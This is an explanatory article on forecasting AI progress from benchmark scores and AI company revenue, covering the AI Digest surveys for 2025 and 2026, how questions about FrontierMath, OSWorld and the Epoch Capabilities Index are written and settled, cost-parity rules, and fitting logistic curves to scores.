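# Forecasting AI progress from benchmark scores and company revenue

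## What benchmark forecasts are and who collects them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Benchmark forecasting means predicting the best score that any AI system will have reached on such a test by a set date. The people who collect these predictions often also ask how much the leading AI companies will be earning by then. Two organizations, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, have run public surveys of this kind for 2025 and 2026. AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, publishes explainers and demonstrations about AI. The AI Futures Project is a research group. One of its researchers, Eli Lifland, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and their capabilities surge.

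One question from the first round asked how well AI systems would do on a benchmark called FrontierMath by the end of 2025. The test consists of several hundred original mathematics problems, and respondents had to predict the highest percentage that any AI system would have solved by that date. Beside the question, they saw a baseline, or current value, of 2% (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). AI Digest was the judge, with Lifland in charge of the decisions. The question's resolution, or official answer, was 40.7%.

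The baseline for the survey's FrontierMath question changed while people were still answering. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and in December OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a reported FrontierMath score of about 24%. The organizers added that score to the question but marked it as unconfirmed because they did not know what the run had cost. Of the 413 forecasters on the final leaderboard, 138 had answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it, starting from a baseline twelve times as high.

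Each respondent gave a central estimate, a number they thought the true score was equally likely to be above or below. The median forecast is the middle estimate when all of them are ranked, and for FrontierMath it was 40%. A few careless answers of 100% hardly change the median, though they would raise an average.

Respondents could also add an 80% interval, a range such as "25% to 60%" that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI counted 353 people who answered the FrontierMath question, but only 132 of them gave a valid interval, so there is much less evidence about how sure respondents were than about what they expected.

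### Why forecasters like benchmarks

Binksmith and colleagues wrote the survey when people were arguing loudly about whether AI progress was "hitting a wall" and whether human-level AI was close. These arguments are hard to settle. For example, the survey asked in what year there would be an even chance of machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents said 2030 or earlier, and nobody could check those answers at the end of 2025.

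A benchmark score is easier to work with because it is a public number, and AI companies like to announce new ones throughout the year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts a coding benchmark first when it presents a new model. The judge can settle the question within days of the deadline. Forecasters can usually extrapolate from past scores, too. Epoch AI suspects that the 2025 respondents did worse on real-world questions partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from.

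Baselines can still be wrong. For the cybersecurity benchmark, the organizers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

### The five benchmarks of the 2025 survey

Binksmith and colleagues chose five tests that are at least somewhat relevant to whether AI systems could do AI research themselves. The first three below are clearly relevant because they involve a lot of coding. Epoch AI calls the relevance of the last two more debatable.

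RE-Bench comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. It has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip or fine-tuning an old language model. Because the problems are measured in different ways, METR converts each result to a common scale, where 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is that of a strong human reference solution, and averages the seven. Scores can exceed 1. Epoch AI averaged the estimated maximum for each task and got 1.82, but some respondents forecast higher scores, apparently without having checked this limit. The skilled engineers METR tested had a median score of 0.05 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and was scored on its best one.

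SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. For each problem, the AI system gets the code and a description of the problem, edits the code, and passes if the project's automatic tests pass.

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs. Human teams solved every task, and the fastest team on each took between two minutes and almost 25 hours.

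OSWorld tests ordinary computer use with 369 tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks without having seen them before.

A computer can check the answers to FrontierMath's problems, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI to create the benchmark and has access to the problems and solutions, apart from a set of 50 held back. This matters to forecasters because OpenAI is also one of the companies competing for a high score. Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025, but the survey question covers only the original three.

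### What else the 2025 round covered, and why revenue

The full round had eleven forecasting questions, all of them optional.

| Question, as of 31 December 2025 | Value at the time of the survey |
|---|---|
| Best score on RE-Bench | about 0.6 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) |
| Best score on Cybench | 35% |
| Best score on OSWorld | 24.5% |
| Best score on FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) |
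| Will OpenAI report a cybersecurity risk of Medium or higher? | Low |
| Will OpenAI report a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk of High or higher? | Medium |
| Will OpenAI report a persuasion risk of High or higher? | Medium |
| Will OpenAI report a model autonomy risk of Medium or higher? | Low |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion |
| Share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | under 0.5% |

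The four risk questions relied on a scorecard in which OpenAI graded the dangers of its own models before adding safeguards. Questions that depend on a company's own measure can become unanswerable when the company changes it. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the grading scheme and dropped persuasion, which left the persuasion question without an answer.

The forecasts include revenue because a rising test score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone finds the system more useful. Annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) is a rough measure of what customers will pay for. Binksmith and colleagues limited the question to three companies that sell only AI, because outsiders can't easily separate Google's or Microsoft's AI income from the rest of their revenue. They called the narrower sum "a fairer test of the economic value of the AI models themselves". This test is still imperfect,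 because revenue also depends on prices and on how well a company sells.

Because the survey asks both kinds of question, respondents can check the common belief that people underestimate AI progress on benchmarks and overestimate AI's usefulness in the real world. Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who took part, described this belief on her blog Planned Obsolescence. In her own 2025 answers, she overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated real-world usefulness.

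### Surveys, markets, panels and trend lines

The AI Digest exercise is a survey in which people answer by a closing date and can't change their answers afterwards. The 421 respondents in the 2025 round came mostly through AI Digest's posts on X and its newsletter, so the median forecast reflects a group that was far from a random sample, even of people who work on AI. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in the field, mostly five years or less. Three-quarters put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, above 10%.

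The organizers' questions also appeared on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform whose members can revise their predictions while a question is open. Metaculus' FrontierMath question (2024) opened on 4 December 2024 and was due to close at the end of 2025. Its median was 65.7% with 15 forecasters, far above the survey's 40%. Metaculus showed 42.4% with 22 forecasters, which was close to the eventual answer. Metaculus and the survey are hard to compare because a Metaculus member who updates in November has seen most of the year's scores, while the survey's respondents had to commit in January.

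Manifold is a prediction market where people trade on outcomes with play money, and the price of an outcome serves as its probability. In *OpenAI 2026 revenue*, traders bet on ranges such as $25 billion to $30 billion. Manifold's market on the FrontierMath question used AI Digest's answer to decide the outcome. At one point before it closed, traders gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and only 9% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the answer fell. The usual argument for prediction markets is that anyone who thinks a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, but this incentive is weaker with play money.

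An expert panel begins by choosing its respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tracks the views of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists every month, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute separates the groups' answers, so it can show where they disagree. In the spring of 2026 it asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI systems would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The groups differed much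 more on when the figure would reach eight hours, with experts forecasting 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037.

A modelled trend is a line fitted to past data and extended into the future. Epoch AI makes such forecasts from the data it collects on benchmarks, computing power and company finances. It also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on that scale, meaning the best result by any system so far, has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models of the older type.

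Epoch AI extrapolated revenue trends to project that Anthropic's annualized revenue would overtake OpenAI's in August 2026, at roughly $43 billion, if Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. It added that this was not an all-things-considered forecast, because such fast growth often slows as companies get larger. Survey respondents can account for that slowdown in their forecasts, which simply extending a fitted line does not do.

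Forecasts from models can also depend on opinion. The AI Futures Project's model of when AI will automate coding relies on METR's measurements of task length, but someone has to decide how long a task an AI system must handle before coding counts as automated. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one researcher cut that length from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him.

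Some forecasters are now AI systems. Metaculus runs tournaments for AI bots, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes models like ChatGPT and Claude that people have adapted for forecasting. It reports that one user beat two large prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket.

### The 2026 round

The second survey stopped taking answers on 25 January 2026, and its questions are about how things will stand on 31 December. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists four subjects: benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion.

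The benchmark part also covers measures other than scores on single tests. Manifold's copies of the questions include *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* and *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Respondents had to predict how many months the time horizon takes to double.

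One question covers public opinion, using polls by the firm YouGov, and Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* reproduces it. The answer is the percentage of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the percentage who think the reverse. A trader on Manifold gave the previous result as minus 11 points.

In 2025 there was no separate question about uplift, the gain in productivity that people get from using AI. Uplift is closer than a test score to what many forecasters care about, but it is harder to measure. METR (2026) has been paying software developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they choose, provided they do about half of the work without AI. A growing share of developers no longer want to take part on those terms. Of those who do, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The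 study therefore tends to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI, and METR concludes that its estimate of uplift is probably a lower bound.

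## How a question about a future score is written and settled

The survey's FrontierMath question fits on one line, but it comes with several paragraphs of rules, called resolution criteria. They cover which version of the test counts, whose measurements the judge will use, which AI systems are eligible, what happens to late results and who decides doubtful cases. Small differences in these rules can change the official answer by five or ten points.

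The 2026 question about the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale that combines many benchmarks, is a good example. Under the basic rule in Manifold's copy, the answer is the highest ECI score that Epoch AI reports as of 31 December 2026. The other rules cover cases where that score could be unfair, or no longer comparable to the scores that forecasters saw in January.

### Choosing the benchmark

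A benchmark has to be hard enough that scores can keep rising for a year. In the 2025 survey, respondents who answered late saw a best score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* cites analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems are faulty, so even a perfect system would probably have scored between 90% and 95%. Scores could therefore rise only about 20 points over the whole year, which made it hard to tell forecasters who expected steady progress from those who expected a surge.

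OpenAI has since given up on the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites growing contamination, meaning that models have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training. It recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

The official answer is the best score anyone has measured, so it also depends on which systems someone has tested. For the RE-Bench question, the answer was 1.13, from an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might well have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The question was about the original seven tasks, but the evaluation covered only five. Leaving out two tasks can shift the average in either direction, because the highest achievable score varies between tasks, from an estimated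 1.25 to 2.53.

It is hard to find a benchmark that stays both difficult and popular, because developers work to raise any score they treat as a headline result. Epoch AI mentions that some people have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. An index like the ECI avoids part of this problem because Epoch AI can add new tests as systems master the old ones, and the scale has no maximum.

### Fixing the version

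A benchmark can change before a question about it is settled. The organizers tied the Cybench question to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 paper, in case the benchmark's creators added new ones. When a trader asked what would happen if a harder tier were added to FrontierMath, the organizers replied on Manifold that only the original benchmark would count, and that they expected Epoch AI to share separate scores for it.

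Questions about OSWorld were harder to settle because its creators update it continuously. In July 2025 they changed most of the tasks and released the new version as OSWorld-Verified. They have since revised another 10% of the task instructions, and about 10% of the tasks use live data from the web. A judge can't convert a score from one version to the other by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Traders who compared the two versions in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% on the original to almost 36% on the new version, while OpenAI's computer-using agent fell from 36% to about 31% when it was allowed 100 steps.

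Lifland, the judge, wrote in the same discussion that the original version should count "as best we can estimate". If OSWorld's authors could not supply a score for it, he would estimate one himself or cancel the question. By then the public leaderboard had moved to the new version, and at least one trader concluded that the new version's scores were eligible.

Epoch AI also corrected the official answer after publication, from 66.3% to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. Manifold, where people bet on ranges, paid out on 70% to 80%, but 60% to 70% would have won under the earlier figure.

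A score is also easy to misread when a benchmark has several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The official 2025 answer for OSWorld was also 72.6%, but OSWorld 2.0 is a different test, so the match does not mean that progress stopped.

Epoch AI gives an error rate of 43% for the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three original tiers. If no system can score on a faulty problem, the highest possible score was about 57%, and the official 40.7% was about 71% of that maximum. Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey had thought that a forecast of 75% was not unreasonable, but on these figures no system could have reached it.

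The ECI is designed to change. It combined 37 benchmarks when the organizers wrote the question, and Epoch AI's current list has 59. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added tests counted toward the index. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a model's score can shift slightly when other models get new results. Epoch AI also set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says it may revisit those two points.

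Under the question's rules, the judge uses the latest official figures if Epoch AI changes its method, rescales the scores or swaps benchmarks. If the numbers no longer mean the same thing, the judge can convert them to something comparable with the old scale or declare the question ambiguous. For example, if Epoch AI moved GPT-5 from 150 to 100 and lowered every other score by the same amount, the top score would fall by 50 points although no AI system had become worse. The judge would presumably add the 50 points back.

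Small revisions are harder to handle because they look like ordinary noise. Epoch AI gives o1-mini an ECI of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. That interval is as wide as each five-point range that Manifold's traders are betting on. A score of exactly 160 belongs to the range from 160 to 165, and a slight revision could move it into the range below.

### Whose measurement counts

Three figures for o3's performance on FrontierMath were in circulation. OpenAI reported 25.2%, and Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, a separate market on the highest publicly reported score, used that as its starting point. The AI Digest survey showed about 24%, the organizers' estimate of what o3 could do at a reasonable cost. Epoch AI's best measurement was about 18.7%.

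The survey's baseline therefore came from OpenAI's testing, but the official answer came from Epoch AI's. The rise from the 24% baseline to the 40.7% answer was about 17 points, while the rise on Epoch AI's measurements alone was 22. Someone who correctly predicted the 22-point rise and added it to the question's baseline would have forecast about 46% and been marked down for it.

Such gaps have ordinary causes. According to notes on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one set of results came from 180 problems and another from 290. OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, which one trader said was more than double Epoch AI's figure. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* attributes most of that difference to OpenAI testing its best internal version while Epoch AI tested the public one.

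Even on a simple multiple-choice test, a model's score depends on the settings the tester chooses. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that when Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score varied between 74% and 80% depending on the settings. The effect is larger on tests like SWE-bench Verified, where a model works through many steps with software tools. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results, but it often can't explain why its scores differ from those of other testers, because they don't publish their settings.

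A question writer can avoid most of these arguments by naming one source. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* accepts only results on Epoch AI's own page, with one attempt per problem. Anyone can check the answer, but a better result elsewhere does not count. The survey's rules did not specify a source, and in the autumn of 2025, traders on Manifold were still arguing about whether OpenAI's 32% was valid. One said that companies have every incentive to inflate their results. Another replied that OpenAI had tested a more elaborate system and had not cheated. An earlier version of the market had already paid out based on the 32%, before any AI Digest ruling that the traders knew of.

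Developers also decide which results to publish. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a research review, lists misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the systemic flaws in benchmarking. Hiding a poor score doesn't affect a forecasting question about the *best* score, but withholding a strong one lowers the answer, and publishing only the best of several test runs raises it.

Some respondents to the 2025 survey expected developers to withhold strong results on Cybench, because a high score on a hacking test might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason their forecasts were too low. The official answer was 82%, so at least one high score was published.

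Selective reporting can also affect the ECI. Cybench is one of 14 benchmarks for which Epoch AI relies on scores reported by developers. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick these scores, and balances them with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since a developer can also train a model to do well on particular tests.

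### Which systems are eligible

Under the ECI question's rules, any AI system counts if it works within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over the people it is compared with. The system may use tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run code, plan its steps or check its work. It may not have internet access if the people didn't, or have several answers marked automatically if they had to hand in one.

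The second restriction is mostly about pass@k, a method in which a system makes k attempts at each problem and the problem counts as solved if a grader with access to the right answer finds any attempt correct. This can raise a score greatly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found that the best single run by any model had solved 29% of the problems, while 57% had been solved at least once across all runs by all models.

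Whether it is fair to score a model on the best of several attempts (pass@k) depends on how the humans took the test. The organizers rejected pass@k for FrontierMath because mathematicians normally have to settle on one answer, and for OSWorld because the students apparently had one try at each task. They accepted it for RE-Bench because, according to Manifold's copy of that question, the engineers in that study could also see their scores as they worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best-of-128 result could therefore serve as the baseline for RE-Bench.

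The rule for SWE-bench Verified excluded a score that forecasters had already seen, OpenAI's 71.7% for o3. It was a best-of-five score, and Binksmith and colleagues explained in May 2025 that they would not count it because working programmers can't see the hidden tests that decide whether a fix is correct. The best eligible score in December 2024 was 62%, so respondents who started from 71.7% were almost ten points too high, which may have contributed to their overestimate of the final result.

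A system may use many attempts in other ways. For example, it can work on a problem a hundred times and submit its most common answer, because it chooses that answer without the grader's help. The organizers said on Manifold that they were inclined to accept this as long as it cost no more than paying a human, since people also try several approaches before they answer.

Comparisons can be unfair to AI systems, too. In a competition that Epoch AI held for eight teams of mathematicians, about 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* notes that this resembles pass@8, while the AI model in the comparison had only one attempt. It gives 20% to 30% as a fairer estimate of human performance.

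The ECI question restricts pass@k separately for each benchmark because the benchmarks work too differently for a single rule. This is awkward in practice because Epoch AI publishes one combined number, so a judge who objected to a score on one of the 59 tests would have to re-estimate the index without that score or ask Epoch AI to do so.

If contamination has raised a score substantially, the judge can adjust or disqualify it. The rules include no method for calculating the adjustment, and outsiders seldom know exactly what was in a model's training data.

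It can also be unclear what counts as "the system". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some requests for safety reasons, and testers can either pass these to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, or mark them as failures. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators' different choices. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in its index. The survey's wording, "any AI system", seems to cover this combination, but crediting the whole score to Claude Fable 5 would be a mistake.

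### The human cost parity rule

A developer can often raise a model's score by spending more money to let it think for longer or try more approaches. Under its rule of human cost parity, the survey therefore counts an AI system's run only if it costs no more than paying people to reach the same score. The 2025 rule was one sentence about computing power and wages. The 2026 version also includes other expenses, such as renting graphics chips for human engineers, and sets out a three-step calculation.

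For example, a test might have ten questions that would cost humans $10, $20, $30 and so on up to $100 to solve, and an AI system might solve 60% of them.

1. Rank the questions by what they would cost humans.
2. Add up the cheapest 60%. The first six questions cost $10 + $20 + $30 + $40 + $50 + $60 = $210. It doesn't matter which six the AI system actually solved.
3. For each question that the AI system failed to solve, add the highest cost in that group. Four questions at $60 each make $240.

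The budget is $210 + $240 = $450. The third step is included because people don't know in advance which questions they will fail to solve. A team that gave up on any question after $60 worth of work would solve the first six, fail the last four and spend $450.

The budget depends on the score:

| AI system's score | Cheapest questions | Allowance for unsolved questions | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
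| 50% | $150 | 5 × $50 = $250 | $400 |
| 60% | $210 | 4 × $60 = $240 | $450 |
| 70% | $280 | 3 × $70 = $210 | $490 |
| 100% | $550 | $0 | $550 |

A run that cost $480 and solved six questions would be over budget, but it would qualify if it had solved a seventh.

RE-Bench is one of the few benchmarks with good cost figures for both AI and human attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 128 attempts at each task cost about $1,300. Binksmith and colleagues put the cost of eight-hour human attempts at about $1,500 each. The human attempts had a slightly higher median score, but they accepted Claude's result as cheaper than human work.

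OpenAI had shown two scores for o3 on FrontierMath, about 8% and 25%, without saying what either had cost, so the organizers had to guess. On Manifold, they first guessed that o3 had cost $20 per problem for the lower score and $10,000 per problem for the higher one. They thought a human could score 8% on a budget of $200 per problem, or about four hours of a graduate student's time, and 25% on $1,000 per problem, or about three days.

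They then drew a line through each pair of points, with cost on a logarithmic scale. The lines crossed at a score of about 16%. Below that score o3 was cheaper than people, and above it o3 was more expensive. This assumes that each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points. METR (2026) notes that many studies report roughly this relationship when models get more computing power to answer a question.

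The organizers soon revised their guesses for o3 to $7 and $1,200, partly because they decided they had misread an Epoch AI employee's post about costs. The lines now crossed at about 24%, so the revision alone raised o3's eligible score by half. The survey used this new score as its baseline.

The rule is reasonable in principle, since a result that costs far more than human work has little practical use, but it is hard to apply. When CoAct-1 reached almost 61% on OSWorld in August 2025, its developers did not report the cost, and a trader on Manifold assumed that it qualified. The rule is even harder to apply to the ECI. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark, whatever the setting for how long the model thinks, so the published index does not show what a score cost. A strict judge would need estimates of human and AI costs for dozens of tests. In practice, the rule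 probably serves only to throw out an absurdly expensive result.

### Deadlines and late results

A model can be released before the deadline and get its score afterwards. This can happen with the ECI because Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a score. A system released in the last week of December 2026 might not get a score until January.

The judge may still include such a model if the delay gave it no unfair advantage. For example, the scaffolding used in the test should have been available in 2026. This exception keeps the answer from depending partly on how busy Epoch AI's staff were over the holidays. But the rules give no final date, so forecasters don't know exactly how long the judge will wait.

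A baseline can also go out of date while a survey is still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, which included a question about task length, opened on 20 April. The institute reports that on 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results. Late respondents could look up a result that earlier respondents didn't have. AI Digest had the same problem with o3 and reported the forecasts from before and after the announcement separately.

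### Strict rules and the judge's discretion

Under the ECI rules, Lifland makes the final decision. His rulings on the 2025 questions also decided the matching bets on Manifold.

Settling several of the 2025 questions required discretion. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk ambiguous because OpenAI had changed its grading scheme. They later settled it as "yes" because, as Epoch AI explains, GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard, which included giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat. Two other risk questions were easy to settle because OpenAI's models had reached the relevant levels before the scorecard changed. Only the persuasion question was left unsettled.

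The alternative is to cancel a question whenever its source changes. A Manifold market on OSWorld-Verified does this if anyone substantially modifies or discontinues the benchmark. The rule is clear, but in the 2025 survey it would have discarded 352 people's forecasts about OSWorld. A strict reading of "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks" would also have excluded the five-task result.

Even a strict rule leaves some decisions open, such as whether a correction to a score comes too late to count. The Tier 4 market relied on Epoch AI's page at the end of 2025. On 23 January 2026, Epoch AI corrected a fault in its grading and another in the wording of a problem, and changed the scores of several models.

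When a judge has discretion over how a question is settled, forecasters have to predict the judge's decisions as well as the technology. They may also worry that the judge has a conflict of interest. Lifland chose the scoring method and made the rulings, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project took part, one of them finishing 10th out of 413. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason, according to the AI Futures Project. The organizers also published their reasoning for each answer, so anyone who suspected favouritism could check it.

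A sensible compromise is to name one source and decide in advance what will replace it. Under the 2026 question about METR's time horizons, a new set of tasks from METR counts if it is clearly a successor and comparable in difficulty. This prevents an argument about which version to use, but revisions can still distort measured growth. A trader on Manifold pointed out that METR's revised measurements had raised the figures for late 2025. Growth in 2026 would then start from a higher point and look slower, even if the new models were just as good.

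## Extending the curve of a single benchmark

To forecast a benchmark score, forecasters usually start by plotting the best scores so far against the date and extending the trend to the deadline. A straight line often works well enough over a few months, but it fails over longer periods because no system can score more than 100%.

### From a straight line to an S-shaped curve

Suppose the best score on a test rises from 20% to 50% in a year. A straight line adds 30 points every year, so it gives 80% after one more year and an impossible 110% after two.

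Most researchers use a logistic curve instead. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off below a ceiling:

score = c / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here t is the time in years, c is the ceiling, b determines how quickly the score rises, and a moves the whole curve earlier or later. The formula is easier to use in a rearranged form:

score / (c − score) = exp(a + bt)

The left side divides what AI systems have achieved by what is left to gain. On a logistic curve, this ratio grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 100%, a rise in the score from 20% to 50% in one year quadruples the ratio, from 20/80, or 0.25, to 50/50, or 1. After another year the ratio is 4, which means a score of 80%, and a year later it is 16, which means a score of 94%.

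If some questions are faulty and the real ceiling is 90%, the ratio goes from 20/70 to 50/40. It grows slightly faster, by a factor of about 4.4, but the score has less room to rise and the forecasts are lower.

| Years after the 50% score | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Logistic, ceiling 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 76% |
| 2 | 110% | 94% | 86% |
| 3 | 140% | 98% | 89% |

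The straight line and the first logistic curve agree after one year only because the score in the example passes through 50%, the curve's midpoint. A logistic curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, so the score rises as much in the year after the midpoint as in the year before.

Scores may not follow this shape, but it is a reasonable guess if AI systems improve steadily and most questions are of middling difficulty, with a few very easy and a few very hard. If the questions cluster at a few levels of difficulty, the score may rise in steps.

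Some forecasters look at a benchmark's questions instead of extending a curve. Epoch AI describes about 25% of the original FrontierMath problems as undergraduate level, 50% as graduate level and 25% as research level. Its reviewer had thought 75% a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, partly because systems that could solve most of the graduate problems would score about that much. He later concluded that the three levels did not cleanly separate the problems AI systems could solve from those they couldn't, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

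### How little the early scores reveal

While scores are far below the ceiling, a logistic curve looks almost the same as exponential growth, whatever the ceiling is. If the best score on a test has risen from 2% to 4% in a year, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 60% would fit those scores about equally well.

| Years after the 4% score | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 60% |
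|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 15% | 14% |
| 3 | 26% | 23% |
| 5 | 60% | 44% |

For two years the forecasts differ by less than a point, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation between test runs. Forecasters can estimate the ceiling from the scores only once the scores begin to level off, and by then most of the rise is over.

Early scores are also a poor guide to the slope, because a single lucky or unlucky answer can change the forecast substantially. On a test with 100 questions, one year's best system might solve two and the next year's six. A logistic curve through those scores, with a ceiling of 100%, gives 38% two years after the second score. If the first system had solved one question instead of two, the forecast would be 72%, and if it had solved three, it would be 21%.

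Real tests can be even smaller. The fourth tier of FrontierMath had 48 problems at first, so each was worth about two percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through its web app and one through Epoch AI's usual set-up. The model solved six problems in each run, and eight different problems across the two.

Two people who both say they are extrapolating can reach quite different answers. In the 2025 survey, respondents with middling forecasts for RE-Bench tended to rely on past rates of improvement, but Epoch AI found that their extrapolations varied and that it was often unclear what data they had used.

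### Tests on models the curve had not seen

Researchers can test a forecasting method without waiting years. They hide the scores of the newest or strongest models, fit a curve to the rest, and check how well it predicts the hidden scores.

Early work of this kind mostly plotted scores against computing power instead of the date. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to the computing power used in training. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that the combined score was predictable but scores on individual tasks were not. This is discouraging for anyone forecasting one narrow test, because irregularities that cancel out in an average remain in a single score.

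In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had more success predicting performance on individual tasks. They kept the logistic shape but replaced computing power with a few numbers that summarize a model's results on standard tests. Developers differ in how much ability they get from the same computing power, and using test results instead accounts for much of that difference.

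"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used data on 77 models from 21 families. It fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and used them to predict the results of the 30 larger ones. The tasks included four from BIG-Bench, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, on which earlier researchers had reported that ability appeared suddenly as models grew. The curves, which were based on models' scores on other benchmarks, predicted the larger models' scores well, even when most of the models used for fitting had done poorly. Curves based on computing power were much less accurate. The paper's formulas were published in May 2024 and held up when later tested on 20 models released after that date.

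Pimpale and colleagues point out that this method needs a new model's results on other tests, which nobody has until the model exists. It shows that scores on different tests move together but gives little information about when they will move, so it isn't enough to forecast next December's best score.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a curve stays accurate as training methods improve. They used thousands of openly available models and six tests. For each amount of computing power, they estimated the score that 98% of models do not exceed, again using a logistic curve with a ceiling. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next three months.

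On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A more flexible curve did no better on the newer models, which gives some support to the simple logistic shape. But the gain from using computing power to predict scores was modest: the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored it. The researchers also compared only models within the range of computing power that the earlier ones had covered, and new records often come from models outside that range.

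The curve did worst on difficult mathematics problems, where progress was fastest and ability kept rising at the same computing power. For models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

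### Predictions with a date attached

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the best score on a given date, which is what a forecaster actually needs to do. They compared six methods on 38 models and the same six tests that Zhang and colleagues later used. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then fitted it to the first two to predict the third, and so on.

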